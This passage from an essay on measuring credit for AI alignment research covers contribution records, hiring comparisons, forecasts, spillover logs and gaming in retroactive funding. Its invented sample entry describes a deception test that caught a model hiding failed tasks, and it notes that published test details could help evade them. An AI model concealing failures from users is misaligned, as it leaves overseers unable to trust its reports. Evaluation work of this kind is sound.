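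Pay would be an even worse measure in alignment. Lane and colleagues suggest treating higher pay as a return on research spending. By that standard, an alignment researcher who left for a better-paid job making models more powerful would count as a success. An alignment version of UMETRICS would have to record what people work on, which payroll data doesn't include.

The field would also need to give organizations a reason to take part. *A Linked Data Mosaic for Policy-Relevant Research on Science and Innovation* (Chang, Garner and colleagues, 2022) argues that linking datasets is as much an institutional problem as a technical one, because every data holder has to benefit. IRIS, for example, gives universities reports on how much research money reaches suppliers in each congressional district, which the universities can use when dealing with politicians. A training programme might join in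 exchange for current information about its alumni, which it now has to collect through surveys.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the value of linking datasets with a toy formula, in which Q^D questions can be answered with D kinds of information. If Q is 2, three separate datasets with two kinds of information each can be used to answer 3 × 2² = 12 questions, while the same data linked together can be used to answer 2⁶ = 64. They offer this only as a heuristic, and many of the 64 questions would be pointless. But a near-miss comparison requires linking scores from one source to career data from another.

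### The main records

#### Contribution statements

Many journals ask authors to say who did what, using a standard called CRediT. NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* describes it as a set of 14 roles that became an American national standard in 2022. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* defines the roles broadly. "Conceptualization" covers forming the ideas and goals, "resources" includes computing power, and "supervision" includes mentoring by people outside the core team. Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents, explains that each role can also carry a degree of contribution (lead, equal or supporting).

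CRediT describes individuals' contributions, so an alignment version would have to add each person's employer at the time of the work. It would also need a role for foundations that provide money, since "Funding acquisition" credits whoever obtained it, and a role for companies that put a finished method into use.

An expert panel could use contribution statements to decide which organizations to include in a Shapley calculation and to see which parts of the work depended on whom, though the statements would not themselves divide the credit. Teams should agree on them before anyone knows how influential the result will be, because after a success everyone involved has a reason to remember their own role as larger than it was.

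#### Developers' statements

For each model it releases, a developer would list the safety techniques it used in training, testing and monitoring, and where each came from, such as a paper, an outside adviser, a new employee or the company's own earlier work. The developer would also name what it would probably have used instead of each one. For example, it could write, "We adapted this test from a non-profit's published code in March. We would otherwise have kept our older internal test."

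Two sentences like these would be more useful for attribution than many citations, because they connect a piece of research to a model that people use.

#### Applicants and hires

For near-miss comparisons, a programme has to keep each applicant's score, the cutoff, the decision and the person's later jobs. It should also record who gave each score, because two reviewers can easily mean different things by a 7. Comparing their scores for the same applicant would reveal this.

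Employers hold the other half of the story. When a candidate accepts a job, the hiring manager could answer four short questions:

- How many other finalists could have done the job?
- Without this candidate, would you have hired the runner-up, kept looking or left the post empty?
- How long would the post have stayed empty?
- How much less would the alternative hire have achieved in the first year?

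If the manager expects 10 units of work from the new hire in the first year and 8 from the runner-up, the hire adds 2 units, provided the runner-up could have started at once. If the runner-up could only have started six months later, they would have done 4 units that year, so the hire adds 6. Managers will tend to overrate the people they chose, so they should rate the finalists before making the offer. Policy and governance employers would be good ones to survey first, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that information about their needs is quite scarce.

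#### Forecasts made before a project

Before a funder decides on a grant, a few forecasters would estimate when somebody else would produce an equally good result if the funder said no. Researchers could check these forecasts only for the projects the funder turns down, because once a project is funded, nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

Suppose forecasters gave each of 20 rejected projects a 60% chance that someone would produce its result within two years, but only six results (30%) appeared in that time. The forecasters would have overestimated replaceability, and an evaluator should probably lower their forecasts for funded projects too. This adjustment would be imperfect, because the best ideas get funded and may also attract the most rivals. Comparing funded and rejected projects close to the funding cutoff would reduce this problem.

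#### Spending

Cost data should include salaries, computing power and anything an organization received for free. If a team spends $500,000 on salaries and a company gives it $2 million worth of model access, leaving out the gift makes the team look five times as cost-effective as it is. Spending by project is much more useful than an annual total, which can't show whether one good result cost a tenth of the budget or nearly all of it.

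#### Capability spillovers

This log of spillovers would be separate from the record of benefits. For each spillover, it would list the safety work somebody used, when they would otherwise have had something similar, and the evidence.

### A sample entry

The following entry describes an invented project, in which a non-profit and a university develop a test for deceptive behaviour.

| Field | Entry |
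|---|---|
| Result | A test of whether a model conceals its actions from users |
| Dates | Proposed January 2025, published October 2025 |
| Non-profit | Conceptualization (lead), methodology (lead), software (equal) |
| University | Software (equal), validation (lead) |
| First company | Resources (lead): free access to an unreleased model |
| Foundation | Funding provided |
| People paid | Seven, of whom five are authors |
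| Earlier work used | One theory paper; one open-source toolkit |
| Forecast, January 2025 | Without the grant, an equally good test within one year: 40%. In one to three years: 35%. Later: 25% |
| Spending | $400,000 in grants; model access worth $150,000 |
| Adoption | The first company has run the test before every release since December 2025. It would otherwise have used an older internal test |
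| Benefits | The test caught one model that hid failed tasks. The company retrained it before release |
| Capability spillovers | A second company trained an agent on the test's practice tasks, and the agent then completed 4% more tasks in its internal trials |
| Source of spillover report | An engineer at the second company. The non-profit had asked three developers |
| Evidence | Release records for the adoption; no document yet for the spillover |
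| Disputes | The university says that it shared the lead on methodology |

If the three cases in the forecast stand for delays of six months, two years and five years, the expected delay without the grant is 2.15 years.

The entry deliberately omits a field for the net effect, so that people who disagree about how much a 4% improvement matters can use the same entry and reach different totals. It also records the dispute between the university and the non-profit, because forcing them to agree would hide it.

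### Talent Commons

Kairos, a non-profit that runs training programmes for people entering AI safety, may already be collecting some of this data. It has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and one of its projects is Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants. The database is mainly meant to help organizations find people. Kairos' job advertisement for a *Head of Talent Operations* describes programmes like MATS, GovAI and Horizon using it to pass on leads.

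Talent Commons is still a pilot with several organizations in the United States, though Kairos expects to expand it soon. People will be able to see everything in their profiles, add to it, and opt out at any time. Kairos would like the platform to eventually support a system for tracking the impact of programmes, but it does not do so yet.

A recruitment database would need changes before anyone could use it to measure impact. Recruiters want promising people who are looking for jobs, but an evaluator also needs data on people who were rejected or left the field. Those people have the least reason to stay in the database. Kairos also runs several of the programmes that would be evaluated, so somebody else should do the analysis.

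Kairos's estimate of its own impact shows why attribution is difficult. Kairos used an AI agent to look up past participants, checked the results by hand, and found around 80 in full-time roles at core AI safety organizations. It believes it caused a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of these people had taken part only in its programmes. That rules out crediting another programme, but some of them might have entered the field without any programme.

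A commenter on the announcement asked how Kairos would make sure that the people it trains don't help AI companies move faster. Another replied that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth it, because safety is more neglected, and thought Kairos's ratio was much better than that. Neither commenter had figures. If Talent Commons recorded whether each person works on safety, capabilities or both, people debating this question would at least know the ratio.

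### Obstacles

#### Consent and privacy

Applicants gave their details to get a place, so a programme that wants to use their old scores to study their careers needs either fresh consent or a documented legal basis. For future rounds, it can ask for consent with a tick-box on the application form.

Asking applicants for consent before the admission decision also prevents a bias. Suppose 50% of those who just got in and 30% of those who just missed now work in the field, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the programme asks for consent afterwards, the rejected applicants who agree may be mostly those who did well anyway. If 45% of them work in the field, the measured gap shrinks to five points.

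Removing names protects people much less in a field of about 1,100 than in a dataset of 985,000, because colleagues could immediately identify "a former physicist who joined a company's interpretability team in 2025". It would be safer to let one trusted evaluator see the records and publish only figures for groups of, say, ten or more people.

#### Company secrecy

A developer may not want rivals to know how it trains or monitors its models, and a detailed account of its tests could help people evade them. The developer could give the full statement to an outside body, which would publish only where the techniques came from, perhaps a year later. UMETRICS lets universities take part even if they withhold some fields, and the same rule would probably bring in more companies. Analysts would then have to treat a blank field as missing information, not as evidence that the company used nobody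 else's work.

#### Funders' unpublished evaluations

Funders have some good reasons to keep their evaluations private. A frank assessment can damage a small organization, and applicants who know exactly how a funder judges them may write what the funder wants to read. Both reasons weaken once a grant has ended. A funder could then publish its original forecast alongside the outcome, or release combined results for all its grants of one type. At the very least, it could say whether its evaluations include a comparison group without embarrassing any grantee.

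#### Reluctance to report harm

An organization that reports a spillover risks losing its next grant, while one that never looks for spillovers has none on its record. The log should therefore show who looked and how. An entry such as "None found after asking three developers" is useful evidence, but an empty field isn't, because it could mean that nobody looked.

Funders could also ask every applicant to describe the most likely way their project might speed up dangerous AI. If all applicants have to answer, none of them looks bad for naming a risk, and evaluators know what to check later. Outsiders should be able to add entries too, and the organization concerned should be able to reply.

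#### Gaming once credit brings money

People will try to influence any record that determines who gets paid. The best evidence of this comes from retroactive funding, which rewards projects for what they have already achieved instead of what they promise. Optimism, a blockchain network, runs the largest such programme. It has paid out over $100 million and set aside $1.3 billion for future rounds (Briman et al., 2025, *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*).

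Selected members vote on how much each project deserves, and Optimism has changed the rules repeatedly. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) records that the second round used the mean of the votes, and the third and fourth used versions of the median. The choice affects how easily a project's friends can help it. If five voters propose 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 units, the mean is 2.8 and the median is 3. If the last voter proposes 100 instead of 4, the mean rises to 22 and the median stays at 3. Three friends among the five voters could still set the median wherever they liked.

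A better voting rule doesn't help voters who can't judge the projects they are voting on. Optimism's third round had 644 projects, too many for voters to examine properly, and Gitcoin's *Impact Measurement in Retroactive Funding* (2024) notes that some projects gamed how they presented their profiles. Optimism acknowledged that it lacked standard, verifiable measures of impact. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, a post on its forum, concluded that very large rounds turn into popularity contests.

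Rewards can also change behaviour in ways that aren't cheating. Open Source Observer, which analyses data on such projects, found that over 50 had made their code public to apply for the fourth round. That may have been what Optimism wanted, or the projects may have hidden their code again afterwards. In alignment, a reward for published tests might lead companies to publish useful work they now keep private. It might also lead teams to publish tests that are more useful for training stronger agents than for making them safe.

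For 2025, Optimism moved to regular payments based on a mix of metrics and human judgement. This makes it harder to win with a good profile, but a metric gives people a fixed target. It is also unclear how well the funding works. Open Source Observer found that activity increased among most funded projects, but it was rising on similar networks too. Several such programmes have distributed more than $150 million over six years, yet *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, still lists measuring impact as an unsolved problem.

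In an impact market, investors fund a project at the start and receive a share of any prize it later wins. According to *What happened to impact markets?*, the charitable funding platform Manifund still considers this the best system known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, although it has spent most of its time since 2023 on ordinary grants and other programmes.

For now, alignment funders would do better to keep contribution records out of any payment formula. People have less reason to distort the records if no money depends on them directly. Some pressure to distort them would remain because funders will read them when choosing grants, so somebody should check a random sample against the underlying documents.

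### What to build first

A small team could build a minimal version of this dataset from existing records. The AI Safety Research Tracker lists papers, several funders publish their grants, and developers name some of their techniques in their safety documents. Linking these records would show who funded which published work and which of that work developers mention.

The team could add near-miss comparisons if programmes agreed to share their scores. Suppose five programmes each supplied 60 applicants just above the cutoff and 60 just below. Looking up all 600 careers would take 150 hours, or 300 if two people checked each one separately without knowing who had got in. One person could do 300 hours of work in about two months, and the sample would be large enough to detect an effect of around 12 percentage points on the share of applicants who work in the field.

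The minimum version would provide almost no information about replaceability, companies' reasons for adopting a technique, or harm. Those need new records, some of which are worthless if collected late. Once people know that a project succeeded, they can't give an honest forecast of what would have happened without it, and a hiring manager will soon forget who the second-choice candidate was. The field should therefore collect forecasts and answers to hiring questions first. Both take little time, and a large funder could introduce them by adding a page to its grant forms.

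Developers' statements will take longer because companies have to agree to them. Contribution statements could begin with a few willing journals, conferences or non-profits. A spillover log needs an independent maintainer.

### Questions that no dataset would settle

Even perfect records would leave some questions open, because nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise. One such question is whether companies would have raced to build stronger models if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Dated plans from Google could show that it was about to launch a similar product, which would make an early race more likely even without ChatGPT. But they couldn't show how investors, rival companies and governments would have reacted to Google's product over the following years.

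It is also hard to determine whether the founding of Anthropic made a catastrophe more or less likely. Forecasts about several hundred grants can be too high for some and too low for others, so the errors partly average out. Errors can't average out in a forecast about a single company. If no catastrophe happens, the records still won't show whether alignment research prevented one or the danger was smaller than people feared.
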